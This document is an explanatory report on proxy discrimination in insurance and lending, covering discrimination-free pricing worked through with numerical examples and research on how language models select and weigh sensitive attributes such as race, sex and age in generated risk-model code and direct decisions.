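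How long a proxy stays useful depends on why the protected attribute predicts the outcome. The gene variant behind Huntington's disease causes the disease in nearly everyone who carries it, so no other data can make the variant redundant. Visits to a support group's website will therefore remain a useful proxy for the variant wherever the law forbids genetic tests. Sex predicts motor claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have lacked a good measure of care. As telematics (driving data from a phone or a device in the car) provides that measure, proxies for sex should become somewhat less useful.

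Sometimes a direct measure exists but the firm has not used it. If height matters for a job but is missing from the employer's data, sex will predict performance because men are taller on average. Netflix viewing habits may then predict performance because they reveal sex. Adding height to the data removes the need for the proxy.

A language model can create this last problem just by drawing up a shortlist of predictors, even if it doesn't set their weights. Suppose men drive more than women, and the model drops annual mileage but keeps occupation. When the weights are fitted to claims data, occupation will absorb part of the effect of mileage, because occupation carries information about sex.

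### Leaving the group out of the model

Statisticians call the underlying mechanism omitted-variable bias. If a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, the predictors that correlate with it absorb part of its effect. With one yes-or-no predictor and one omitted yes-or-no attribute whose effects add up,

fitted effect of predictor = its own effect + (effect of attribute × difference in share).

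The last term compares how common the attribute is among people with the predictor and people without it. The bias disappears if the attribute has no effect on the outcome or is equally common in both groups.

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) treats proxy discrimination as a form of this bias, without making causal assumptions. In one of its examples, a predictor X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance that a customer belongs to the protected group equals X. The expected cost is ½ + X, plus 1 for group members. Without the group variable, the best prediction becomes ½ + 2X, so the coefficient on X doubles.

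An invented example shows what this does to individual customers. Suppose half of an insurer's customers belong to a protected group, A. Of these, 80 percent live in area Z, compared with 20 percent of the other customers. The expected cost of a customer is

100 + 40 if they live in Z + 100 if they belong to A.

An insurer that leaves out group membership and makes no other adjustment will charge the average cost in each area, which is called the unaware price. In Z, 80 percent of customers belong to A, so the price is 100 + 40 + 0.8 × 100 = 220. Elsewhere, 20 percent belong to A, so the price is 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 120. The two prices differ by 100, although living in Z adds only 40 to anyone's expected cost.

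*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a price that removes the excess. It averages the same expected costs using the group's share of all customers, 50 percent, instead of its share in each area. The discrimination-free price is 100 + 40 + 50 = 190 in Z and 100 + 50 = 150 elsewhere. The difference is now 40, so 60 of the original 100 was a proxy effect. The formula for omitted-variable bias gives the same figure: 100 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 60.

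| Customers | Share of all customers | Expected cost | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in Z | 40% | 240 | 220 | 190 |
| Group A, elsewhere | 10% | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Others, in Z | 10% | 140 | 220 | 190 |
| Others, elsewhere | 40% | 100 | 120 | 150 |

Under the unaware price, people in Z who do not belong to A pay 80 more than their expected cost because most of their neighbours belong to A. The discrimination-free price reduces this excess to 50.

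Group A still pays more on average under the discrimination-free price, at 182 compared with 158 for everyone else, because more of its members live in Z and living there adds to costs. The gap is 24, down from 60 under the unaware price. Removing a proxy effect therefore does not necessarily equalize what groups pay. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a price free of proxy discrimination fails all three of the most popular tests of group fairness.

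In general, let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with predictors x and protected attribute d. The two prices are

unaware price = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(d | x),

discrimination-free price = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(d).

The two prices differ only in their weights. P(d | x) is each group's share of customers with the same predictors, so the unaware price implicitly includes a guess about each customer's group. P(d) is each group's share of all customers, which is the same for everyone. Under certain assumptions about causes, the remaining difference of 40 is how much a customer's expected cost would rise if they moved into Z.

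The proxy effect can also hide a risk. If 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of the others lived in Z, the unaware price would be 160 in Z and 180 elsewhere. Z would be cheaper, although living there still adds 40 to everyone's expected cost. The discrimination-free prices would stay at 190 in Z and 150 elsewhere.

In the area example, both sets of prices average 170, which is also the average cost. The totals match whenever the group's effect is added to the effect of the other predictors. In a tariff with a log link, the effects multiply, so the totals usually differ.

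Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with made-up health insurance data covering 589 policy-years and 112 claims. Women claim more often than men, and they make up 85 percent of smokers but only 30 percent of non-smokers. The unaware claim rates are 0.229 a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers, and the discrimination-free rates are 0.200 and 0.184. Over the whole portfolio, the discrimination-free rates add up to 110.77 claims instead of 112. To close the gap, the insurer could add the same small amount to every price or raise every price by about 1.1 percent. It could also close the gap exactly by using weights of 48.3 percent women instead of the true 44.8 percent.

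To use the formula, the insurer needs data on the protected attribute to estimate μ(x, d), even though no customer's price depends on their own group. The insurer also needs data, or an assumption, for every combination of predictors and group. For example, if one level of education is "girls' college degree", there are no male graduates whose costs could be used for the estimate. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that the simplest solution is to drop the education variable.

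### Why a predictor gets its weight

Some predictors cause the risk or measure it directly. Diabetes raises health costs regardless of ethnicity, but it is also more common in some ethnic groups. Lindholm and colleagues would keep such a predictor and remove only the extra weight it gains by standing in for ethnicity. In the area example, they would keep the surcharge of 40 and remove the 60.

Other predictors predict risk only because they indicate group membership. In places where only one ethnic group speaks a certain language, a customer's native language may predict risk mainly because it indicates ethnicity. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for insurance legislators, Prince (2020) gives the example of a motor insurer that uses shopping at a men's clothing store, which predicts claims because it reveals gender. Suppose living in Z added nothing to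 costs, while group membership still added 100. The unaware prices would be 180 in Z and 120 elsewhere, but the discrimination-free price would be 150 everywhere, so living in Z would drop out of the tariff.

A language model can also give weight to a predictor that the scorer's data do not support at all. Suppose every customer has an expected cost of 150, regardless of area or group. An insurer asks a language model for weights, and the model returns a surcharge of 60 for Z, perhaps because its training text associates districts like Z with risk. If the insurer keeps its total income unchanged, it will charge 180 in Z and 120 elsewhere. Group A will pay 168 on average and everyone else 132, although their expected costs are the same.

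These prices are the same as when area predicted costs only through group membership, so nobody could tell from the tariff alone which situation produced them.

The theories described so far do not explain the language model's surcharge. Prince and Schwarcz require the practice to be useful to the firm because of its link with the group, but this surcharge predicts nothing. Omitted-variable bias arises only if the omitted attribute affects the outcome, and here it has no effect. The unaware price and the discrimination-free price would both be 150 if the insurer calculated them from its own data. All of these accounts assume that the score's weights come from recorded outcomes, but this weight came from text.

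The bias may have arisen earlier, in the language model's training text. That text may describe another country or period in which group membership and cost were linked, or it may contain opinions that were never based on data. An insurer cannot check this by rerunning a regression on the text.

The closest precedent is a human underwriter with a stereotype. Prince and Schwarcz cite insurance textbooks from the 1950s that told underwriters to consider applicants' race and ethnicity, and research that found no statistical support for redlining. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, discusses proxies based on inaccurate stereotypes. He suggests measuring the association in the decision-maker's beliefs instead of in the population, but notes that bigots could then "think proxies into existence". With a language model, an insurer can at least elicit and record the assumed weight,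 which is harder with an underwriter's hunch.

When the data don't support a predictor, the records may contradict it or be too few to test it. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, Blier-Wong (2026) warns that a small insurance sample may contain too little evidence to correct an association the model learned in its original training, especially for rare claims. A model's average accuracy can improve while errors persist for particular policyholders.

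The 2024 measure from Lindholm and colleagues would flag the unsupported surcharge, because it compares prices with expected costs, however the insurer set those prices. But it would give the same maximum score to a tariff that varied only with the colour of the car. Someone would still have to check whether the unsupported predictor is linked to a protected group.

### Predictors without names

A reviewer can tell from a name like "postcode" or "native language" that a predictor may carry group information, but may have no such clue when a model derives the predictor from text or images. Blier-Wong points out that the wording of a claim note can reveal someone's language background or social circumstances, and that a photograph taken to assess a roof may also show expensive cars. An embedding of the note or photograph can retain these details along with the ones the insurer wanted.

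Even a named field can measure more than its name suggests. If a language model reads claim notes and fills in a field called "injury severity", the value may depend partly on how fluently the claimant described the pain. Blier-Wong recommends separate definitions for a claimant's description, an adjuster's assessment and a medical diagnosis, because a single field would not show which of them the value came from.

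Embedding fields that an insurer already holds can make group information easier to use, even though it adds no new information about the customer. Tschantz gives a mathematical example in which a protected attribute equals the product of two fields. A model that can only add up weighted fields could not easily recover the attribute from those two, but it could use a third field that approximates their product. An embedding can supply such a field, because the network that produces it combines the parts of a description. In a more realistic example from Tschantz, the language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better once the country is known. Blier-Wong observes that the same re-encoding can help a simple pricing model use a legitimate relationship or exploit a proxy.

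These predictors are hard to inspect, as the French motor study shows. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko used embedding models that turn each description into between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, which they compressed to between 12 and 192 for most of their comparisons. None of the compressed numbers corresponds to a characteristic a reviewer could name, so the GLM's coefficients are visible but hard to interpret.

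Removing a suspicious field is also less straightforward with embeddings. In an ordinary GLM, the analyst deletes one column and the others stay the same, but deleting a field from the description changes the whole embedding. A change in price after the deletion therefore does not isolate the effect of the deleted field. When Blier-Wong and Kusmenko left out the region, the error on unseen policies fell from 0.3229 to 0.3199, possibly because the shorter description contained less noise or overlap.

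They also fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 policies so that customers with similar claim frequencies would have similar embeddings. This improved the predictions. If a protected attribute predicts claims in the insurer's records, the same training might strengthen the traces of that attribute in the embeddings, for the reason Prince and Schwarcz give.

An analyst can try to predict a recorded protected attribute from the embedding. Blier-Wong cautions that a successful prediction does not prove that the attribute affects prices, since the pricing model may not use that part of the embedding. The attribute may also be present even if the prediction fails, because another method might find it, or it might become predictable only in combination with the insurer's other fields.

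### Does being a proxy depend on the outcome?

Researchers disagree about what makes a predictor a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy using only the model and the protected attribute. A computation inside the model is a proxy if its result perfectly predicts the attribute and affects the model's output. Tschantz describes a relaxed version that allows for degrees. Neither version depends on what the model is meant to predict or whether the prediction is right.

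Tschantz thinks this can lead to odd results. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant carries information about race, because the variant is more common in some populations. If a doctor uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia, it seems strange to call it a proxy for race, since the variant has far more to do with the disease than race does. In another of his examples, a gym uses the locker room a member chose to predict which exit they will leave by. The locker room reveals the member's sex, but it helps predict the exit because of where it is in the building.

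Under one alternative definition, which Tschantz attributes to Kraemer and colleagues, a predictor is a proxy for a protected attribute only if the attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the predictor is. Under this definition, the sickle-cell test is not a proxy. In the original area example, the average cost differs by 124 between the groups and by 100 between the areas, so area counts as a proxy.

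But a yes-or-no rule can miss a partial effect. If living in Z added 100 and group membership added 40, the average cost would differ by 100 between the groups and by 124 between the areas. Area would no longer count as a proxy under the rule, although 24 of the 124 difference in the unaware price between areas would still come from group membership. Comparing the unaware price with the discrimination-free price avoids this problem because it measures the size of the effect.

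Definitions that ignore the outcome are useful for reviewing a language model's choices because they can cover an unsupported surcharge on area Z, where area is linked to the group and affects the price. Prince and Schwarcz's definition excludes that surcharge because it has no predictive value. But almost any predictor has some association with race or sex, so an insurer that applied the broad definition literally would have to investigate nearly every field. The association also varies by place. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the US, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta.

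Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" covers several related concerns and has no single clear definition. For language models, it seems sensible to use a broad definition to identify predictors that need checking, and then use outcome data to determine how much of each predictor's weight comes from risk, from the group or from neither.

### The subsidy objection

Critics object that removing proxy effects makes low-risk people subsidize others. In the area example, people who neither belong to A nor live in Z have an expected cost of 100, but their price rises from 120 to 150 when the insurer switches from the unaware price to the discrimination-free price. Across both areas, customers outside group A pay on average 32 more than their expected cost under the unaware price and 50 more under the discrimination-free price.

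Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that such subsidies can lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave and the insurer keeps the costlier ones. If a competitor charged 120 outside Z, it could attract all the customers there, leaving the first insurer with those in Z, who cost 220 on average but pay 190. A rule that binds every insurer would prevent this undercutting, although some low-risk customers might still buy less cover.

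In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) show mathematically that making price classes less informative about group membership can require an insurer to pool people with different expected costs. Their motor insurance example has three groups of equal size and eight expected costs, from 88 to 116. When they merged the eight price classes into two, their measure of how much the classes differ in group composition fell from 0.116 to 0.067, but the typical (root-mean-square) gap between a customer's premium and expected cost rose from zero to about 4.4. On average, the lowest-cost group paid 1.07 more than its expected cost, and the highest-cost group paid 1.12 less.

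This example is weaker evidence against discrimination-free pricing than it may seem. In Hansen and colleagues' model, expected cost depends on a person's risk level and not separately on their group, so there is no proxy effect to remove. Discrimination-free pricing would therefore leave all eight prices unchanged. The subsidies come from the more demanding goal of making prices reveal less about group membership.

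Prince and Schwarcz reply that some laws ban the use of a trait precisely because it predicts costs. These laws are meant to protect people from certain outcomes, even when treating them differently would be rational for the firm. If a proxy makes it harder for someone with a worrying genetic test result to find a job, or for a woman who has reported domestic abuse to buy life insurance, the harm does not depend on how the model produced its prediction. On this view, the subsidy is part of the law's purpose.

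The alternative also matters, because the unaware price already contains subsidies. Under it, some people pay far more than their expected cost because of where they live. Any tariff that groups people into classes pools some people whose risks differ. Blier-Wong notes that a finer classification can remove an implicit subsidy and raise a household's premium even though the physical hazard it faces has not changed.

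The reply is most convincing where lawmakers have knowingly banned a predictive attribute, as the EU has done with sex in insurance pricing. It leaves open which attributes they should ban, and the subsidies remain. But the objection does not apply to removing an unsupported surcharge. In the example where every customer has an expected cost of 150, dropping the language model's surcharge for Z would make every price match expected cost, so nobody would subsidize anyone.

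## Which predictors language models put into risk models

When an analyst asks a language model to write a program that trains a risk model, the program has to list the columns to train on, so researchers can count which predictors the language model chose. Language models often include race, sex and age. Researchers can also ask a language model to decide about a person directly, then change one detail, such as the name, and see whether the decision changes. These direct decisions usually respond much less to race, sex and age, although some studies of lending and insurance claims have found sizeable gaps.

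### Race, sex and age in generated code

*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on writing machine learning pipelines, programs that load a dataset, select the input columns and train a model. The seven tasks were to predict health insurance charges, creditworthiness, criminal reoffending, income, employee performance, bar exam results, and violent crime rates in US communities. Each prompt listed the available attributes and told the language model that it could use any of them but should use only useful ones. The researchers prepared 50 versions of the prompt for each task, shuffled the attributes, and varied the type of model they requested, from logistic regression to neural networks.

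Each list contained up to 11 ordinary predictors, such as body mass index and smoking for insurance charges, and two or three attributes that the researchers classed as sensitive. The sensitive attributes were mostly race, sex and age, but they also included region in the insurance data, city in the employment data and the foreign-born population in the crime data. The researchers added three nonsense attributes to every list as a control: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Another language model then read each program and listed the attributes that influence the program's predictions. It was right 98 percent of the time on a hand-labelled sample.

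On average, a sensitive attribute appeared in 88.3 percent of the pipelines. When the researchers asked for if-then rules instead, the average was 58.7 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 87.7 and 59.2 percent, and one sentence in the body gives 83.3 percent for pipelines. The results for the ten models average 88.2 and 58.7, so the main figures in the body look right.)

| Language model | Sensitive attributes in pipelines | In if-then rules |
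|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 98.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 92.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 91.9% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 | 89.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.2% | 63.6% |

Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1 percent of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0 percent of the nonsense ones, so it was not copying every column. Bui and colleagues conclude that including sensitive attributes is a deliberate choice. The control supports the narrower conclusion that language models leave out columns that could not plausibly predict the outcome. The prompt asked for useful attributes, and race, sex and age could plausibly help predict most of these outcomes.

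Longer lists of attributes reduced the use of sensitive attributes in rules but had little effect on pipelines. With five ordinary predictors in the crime data, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90 percent of its rules and 95 percent of its pipelines. With 90 ordinary predictors, the figures were 20 and 93 percent. This is probably because the model has to specify the effect of each attribute in a rule, whereas it can add an attribute to a pipeline just by naming the column, and the effect is then estimated from the data.

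Larger models did not reliably use sensitive attributes less often. Among six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the smallest used them most often and the 14-billion version used them least often.

The researchers also tested whether language models can recognize the use of sensitive attributes in finished code. They showed the models 560 programs, half of which used at least two sensitive attributes, and asked whether each program used any. The models' average accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between pipelines and rules. A failure to recognize sensitive attributes in pipelines therefore does not explain why they appear there more often. The result also means that a firm could have a language model check the code before anyone uses it, as Bui and colleagues suggest.

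Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, found much less use of race. They had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions that return a yes-or-no decision, 100 functions per setting, and let the models choose among the available attributes. They then ran every function on real records, changed one attribute at a time, and counted a function as biased if the change altered the decision for more than 10 percent of people.

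| Task | Attribute | Biased functions, GPT-4o | Biased functions, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Sex | 21% | 32% |
| Income | Age | 99% | 100% |
| Income | Marital status | 93% | 93% |
| Income | Sex | 78% | 84% |
| Income | Race | 0% | 0% |
| Reoffending | Age | 82% | 75% |
| Reoffending | Sex | 74% | 69% |
| Reoffending | Race | 7% | 20% |

Part of the conflict comes from the measures, because Bui and colleagues count an attribute however little it matters. The type of code probably matters too. To use race in an if-then rule, a language model has to write out which race gets the worse score, and developers train their models to avoid statements like that. In a pipeline, it only has to include race as a column name. This would explain why, in Bui and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B put race into 94 percent of its pipelines for predicting income, but its use of race in if-then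 rules for the same task was not significantly above zero.

### From a column name to a harm

Training on an attribute such as race creates a risk of discrimination, but Bui and colleagues did not run the programs, so they did not measure any harm. Training will usually give race little weight if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other columns are in the model, but if it does add something, people will get different scores because of their race.

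Leaving race out is not a full remedy either, as the unaware price shows. The study would also count a pipeline as biased if it used race only to compute a discrimination-free price. But the researchers read 180 of the pipelines that used sensitive attributes, and all of them treated those attributes as ordinary predictors.

The average of 88 percent also combines attributes with different legal standing. A US lender may not base a credit decision on race, but age and sex are lawful rating factors in some insurance markets, and an insurer there would probably want them in the model. The crime task does not score individuals.

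Bui and colleagues say little about proxies, apart from region and city, which are closer to possible proxies than to protected attributes. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B selected the poverty rate and the share of owner-occupied homes, along with race and the foreign-born population. Only race and the foreign-born population count towards the bias score. If the language model had dropped those two and kept the others, it would have scored zero, even though poverty and home ownership may carry much of the same information. Bui and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave proxies to future research.

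### Instructions to leave attributes out

To discourage discrimination, Bui and colleagues tried telling the language models to avoid biased code or, more specifically, not to use sensitive attributes. They tested each instruction with and without a request to think step by step. The table shows averages over the nine models other than GPT-5 Mini.

| Instruction | Sensitive attributes in pipelines | In if-then rules |
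|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 60% |
| Avoid biased code | 90% | 58% |
| Avoid biased code, step by step | 82% | 48% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 66% | 47% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, step by step | 58% | 41% |

The general instruction made no difference to pipelines, and more than half still included sensitive attributes under the strictest instruction. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B left out the favourite colour and prime number, writing that they might be irrelevant, but trained on race and the foreign-born population.

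Listing the forbidden columns worked much better. When the researchers told the models not to use "race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city, region", the rate fell from 89.1 to 4.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, from 78.7 to 2.9 percent for Qwen2.5 72B and from 71.2 to 9.3 percent for Gemma 3 27B. CodeGemma 7B, the smallest of the four models in this test, still used the attributes 76.2 percent of the time. The larger models can evidently obey a ban, but when writing code they do not reliably connect the phrase "sensitive attributes" with the columns in the list.

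Chen and colleagues got a similar result. When their prompt explained what protected attributes are and named the one to consider, the share of biased functions fell to zero for every attribute and task. They also tried asking GPT-4o which attributes the task called for before showing it the ones in the dataset. This cut the share of credit functions that depended on sex from 21 to 1 percent, but it raised the share of reoffending functions that depended on race from 7 to 80 percent. A firm that rewords its prompt should therefore check the selected predictors again, even if the new wording has nothing to do with race.

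A firm that knows which columns to forbid can also delete them before it involves a language model. Proxies are harder to forbid because the firm first has to identify them. *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on building decision trees with language models, gives one example of a model helping with this. When instructed to improve gender neutrality on income data, the model dropped relationship and marital status because they could reveal gender, and it considered removing occupation and weekly working hours. A single example doesn't show how often a language model would catch a proxy. In Chen and colleagues' test, which gave no such instruction, 93 percent of the income functions depended on marital status.

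### Credentials, wording and names

When a language model judges people directly, an auditor has to infer what affects its decisions by changing one detail at a time. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, did this with ICE-Guard, a benchmark of 3,000 short cases from ten fields, including loan approval and insurance claims. Each case has two versions that differ in one of three ways:

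- **Demographics:** the name or another sign of a person's identity changes, for example from James Smith to Jamal Washington.
- **Authority:** the source or credential changes, for example from Harvard Medical School to a community college.
- **Framing:** the same fact appears in different words, for example as 95 percent surviving or 5 percent dying.

Across 11 language models, changes in authority altered 5.8 percent of decisions, changes in framing altered 5.0 percent, and changes in demographics altered 2.2 percent. The effects of authority and framing were concentrated in the finance cases, which asked for investment recommendations. In those cases, authority altered 22.6 percent of decisions and framing altered 20.4 percent. Demographic changes altered no more than 4.7 percent of decisions in any field.

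Changes that should not matter, such as punctuation or a synonym, altered about 5 percent of decisions, so the overall averages for authority and framing are close to the noise level. Only the high rates in finance and the 10.9 percent for authority in hiring stand out. Some of the authority effect may also be reasonable. In one example, the source of an investment tip changed from a top analyst at JP Morgan to a retail investor's blog, and a careful person might trust the analyst more.

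The low figure for demographics is reassuring but not conclusive. Each model judged only 100 demographic pairs in this test, so a rate of 2 percent means two changed decisions. The published rates also do not show the direction of the changes. Changes that always disadvantage the same group would have a small but systematic effect, while changes in both directions could cancel out.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried a design that resembles an ordinary risk score. The language model only extracts facts from the case, such as a credit score or debt ratio, and fixed rules make the decision. This reduced the share of altered decisions for seven of nine models, including Kimi-K2.5, where it fell from 5.5 percent to zero. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

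### Race in mortgage decisions

Studies of lending disagree most sharply. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, labelling the applicant as Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve the Black applicants than the white ones, and it set their rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant as Black lowered the chance of approval about twice as much as a 61-point drop in credit score did.

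The gaps were larger for riskier applicants. At a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap 0.47 points. On an average 30-year loan of $334,000, that rate gap adds about $35,700 in interest. Hispanic and older applicants also got worse recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of a difference between men and women or between white and Asian applicants. The racial disparities appeared across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They also appeared when the researchers replaced the race label with a name or city that signalled race.

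Bowen and colleagues compared the model's rates with the outcomes of real loans. Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. When the prompt did not mention race, the model's rates showed no racial gap after adjustment for credit risk. When the prompt mentioned race, Black borrowers got higher rates. This looks like the unsupported surcharge in the area example. The comparison covers only loans that lenders had approved, so it does not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

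*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports racial gaps in interest rates from five other models when the prompt stated the applicant's race. With a short prompt, three of the five had gaps at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points that an earlier study measured in real lending. With more financial detail in the prompt, the gaps in four of the five exceeded that study's estimate for otherwise comparable borrowers.

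By contrast, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no gap. Gemma 3 12B was given 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. It approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27 percent of those with white-associated names. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups alike.

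Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. A race label is a stronger signal than a name, and a small effect can appear in an interest rate but not in a yes-or-no decision. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models with a gap in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, where the prompt stated race and asked for a rate. But Bowen and colleagues also found disparities in approval with names alone, so the form of the signal cannot be the whole explanation. The age of the models may matter too, since Bowen and colleagues ran their main experiment in April 2024.

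In an earlier experiment, Staufer found that tone, spelling mistakes and local references changed the jobs that language models recommended (*LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*). A lender that removes names from a written application would leave these signals in place.

The effects of prompts also varied by task. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias, the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. A similar instruction had no effect on the pipelines in Bui and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that a race column in a program looks like routine data preparation, so it is harder to recognize as bias than a worse decision for a Black applicant.

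### Gender in claims and in paired choices

Huang, Shamim and colleagues, in *Beyond the Binary*, tested six language models on 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the damage. The gender field was set to Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified, and the prompt could also include a matching name and a description of the accident. The models judged whether the claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay. The researchers collected 133,248 evaluations.

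Out of 432 comparisons between gender categories, nine showed a significant difference. Seven of them came from GPT-4o, and all seven concerned the amount paid:

- When the prompt included a name, claimants whose gender was Not Specified got $142 to $288 more than other claimants in five comparisons.
- With a name but no accident description, men got $128 more than women.
- With a description but no name, non-binary claimants got $236 more than men.

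GPT-5 had one significant difference, $136 more for claimants whose gender was Not Specified than for men. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.2 percent of non-binary claimants eligible, compared with 89.4 percent of Not Specified claimants. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had no significant differences.

When the prompt included both a name and a description, none of the six models treated men and women significantly differently. An insurer that ran only this comparison would have passed all six, including GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover every value in the gender field and every form of prompt the insurer uses.

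However, each category had only one name: James, Mary, Alex or Taylor. GPT-4o preferred Not Specified only when the prompt included the name, so it may have been reacting to "Taylor" and not to the missing gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found one apparent pattern among four open-weight models, and it too seemed to come from a single name. Otherwise the models did not reproduce the racial and sex disparities that researchers have documented in human pain assessment, although they were tested on only six medical cases.

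Language models can show a different bias when they compare two people side by side. Rozado (2026, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*) had 20 models choose between pairs of candidates in 24 situations, including a mortgage, a promotion and an eviction. He presented each pair twice with the gender labels swapped, so that men and women had the same qualifications overall. When being chosen was beneficial, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. Removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced this to 54.1 percent. When being chosen was harmful, the models chose almost evenly, picking the man 51.3 percent of the time.

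Ethnicity had very little effect. The models chose white candidates slightly less often for good outcomes, and the difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field. Bowen and colleagues found a far larger effect in the opposite direction in their mortgage results. The models picked the candidate listed first 57.2 percent of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender.

Insurers and lenders usually score people one at a time. Rozado notes that an earlier study of job applicants found a preference for women in paired comparisons, but the results were closer to parity when the models rated each résumé separately. His figures are therefore more relevant to a firm that ranks applicants against each other than to one that prices each policy on its own.

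### Pointing a model to one predictor

A prompt can also change how heavily a language model relies on a predictor that is not itself a protected attribute. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) studied 471 clients of a charity for homeless people. Llama models predicted each client's housing outcome on a four-level scale, from remaining on the street to permanent supported housing. The input was a record of the client's characteristics, with or without a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

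In an ordinary random forest, the most important predictor had been the best housing a client had reached before 2019. The researchers added this information to the prompt and measured the effect on accuracy and fairness. For fairness, they calculated the share of clients who reached a given level whom the model predicted correctly, and compared this share in each racial or gender group with the share among all clients. The table gives the largest gap for any group and level, in percentage points.

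| Language model | Accuracy without pointer | With pointer | Largest gap without pointer | With pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17B, no extra training | 33.1% | 61.5% | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 17B, no extra training, with notes | 47.0% | 59.7% | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| 70B, trained on the charity's data | 70.2% | 69.7% | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| 70B, trained on the charity's data, with notes | 68.6% | 68.6% | 9.7 | 47.0 |

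The pointer greatly improved the 17-billion model's accuracy and widened the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that past housing correlates with race or gender because access to housing has been unequal. If so, a prompt that draws attention to past housing also gives more weight to that inequality. An insurer could cause the same problem by telling a language model that postcode is its most important rating factor.

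The results for the larger model are harder to interpret. The pointer hardly changed its accuracy, but it narrowed the largest gap when the model had no notes and widened it nearly fivefold, to 47 points, when the model had them. The test set had only about 70 clients, and the data contain about four men for every woman, so the test set probably included around 14 women, spread over four housing levels. With groups that small, one or two predictions could change a group's rate by tens of points. The increase is a good reason to repeat the test on more people, but it is weak evidence that the pointer itself widened the gap.

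### Possible explanations

Nobody has established why language models include sensitive attributes in code so often. Bui and colleagues rule out some simple explanations. The models can filter out irrelevant columns and recognize sensitive attributes in finished code. Task difficulty is not the main cause either, since sensitive attributes appeared more often than in if-then rules even when the researchers asked only for the code that loads and selects the data.

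Language models may include race and sex as predictors partly because they learned from programs that do. The income, credit and reoffending datasets are standard teaching examples, and many published programs train on nearly all of their columns. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the models realistic but unpublished datasets with unfamiliar column names and checking whether the models include race and sex less often.

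Tripathy and Buckmann offer some evidence from inside models that make decisions directly. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. In Gemma 3 12B, the average difference between the lists for applications with Black-associated names and those with white-associated names grew from layer to layer, then nearly vanished at the last one. The researchers magnified this difference and added it to the middle layers while the model judged 32 approved applicants with white-associated names. At the highest strength, almost all the approvals became denials. The reverse change, applied to rejected applicants with Black-associated names, had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, the changes had the most effect on applicants with Black-associated names.

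Gemma therefore keeps information about race that could affect its decisions, even though its ordinary decisions show no racial gap. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the result is not just a reaction to any name change. But the researchers magnified the racial difference up to 40 times, so the result shows what the information can do under strong intervention, not what it does in normal use. They attribute the equal treatment to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and avoid harmful answers. They could not compare decisions before and after that training because the earlier version of Gemma approved every application.

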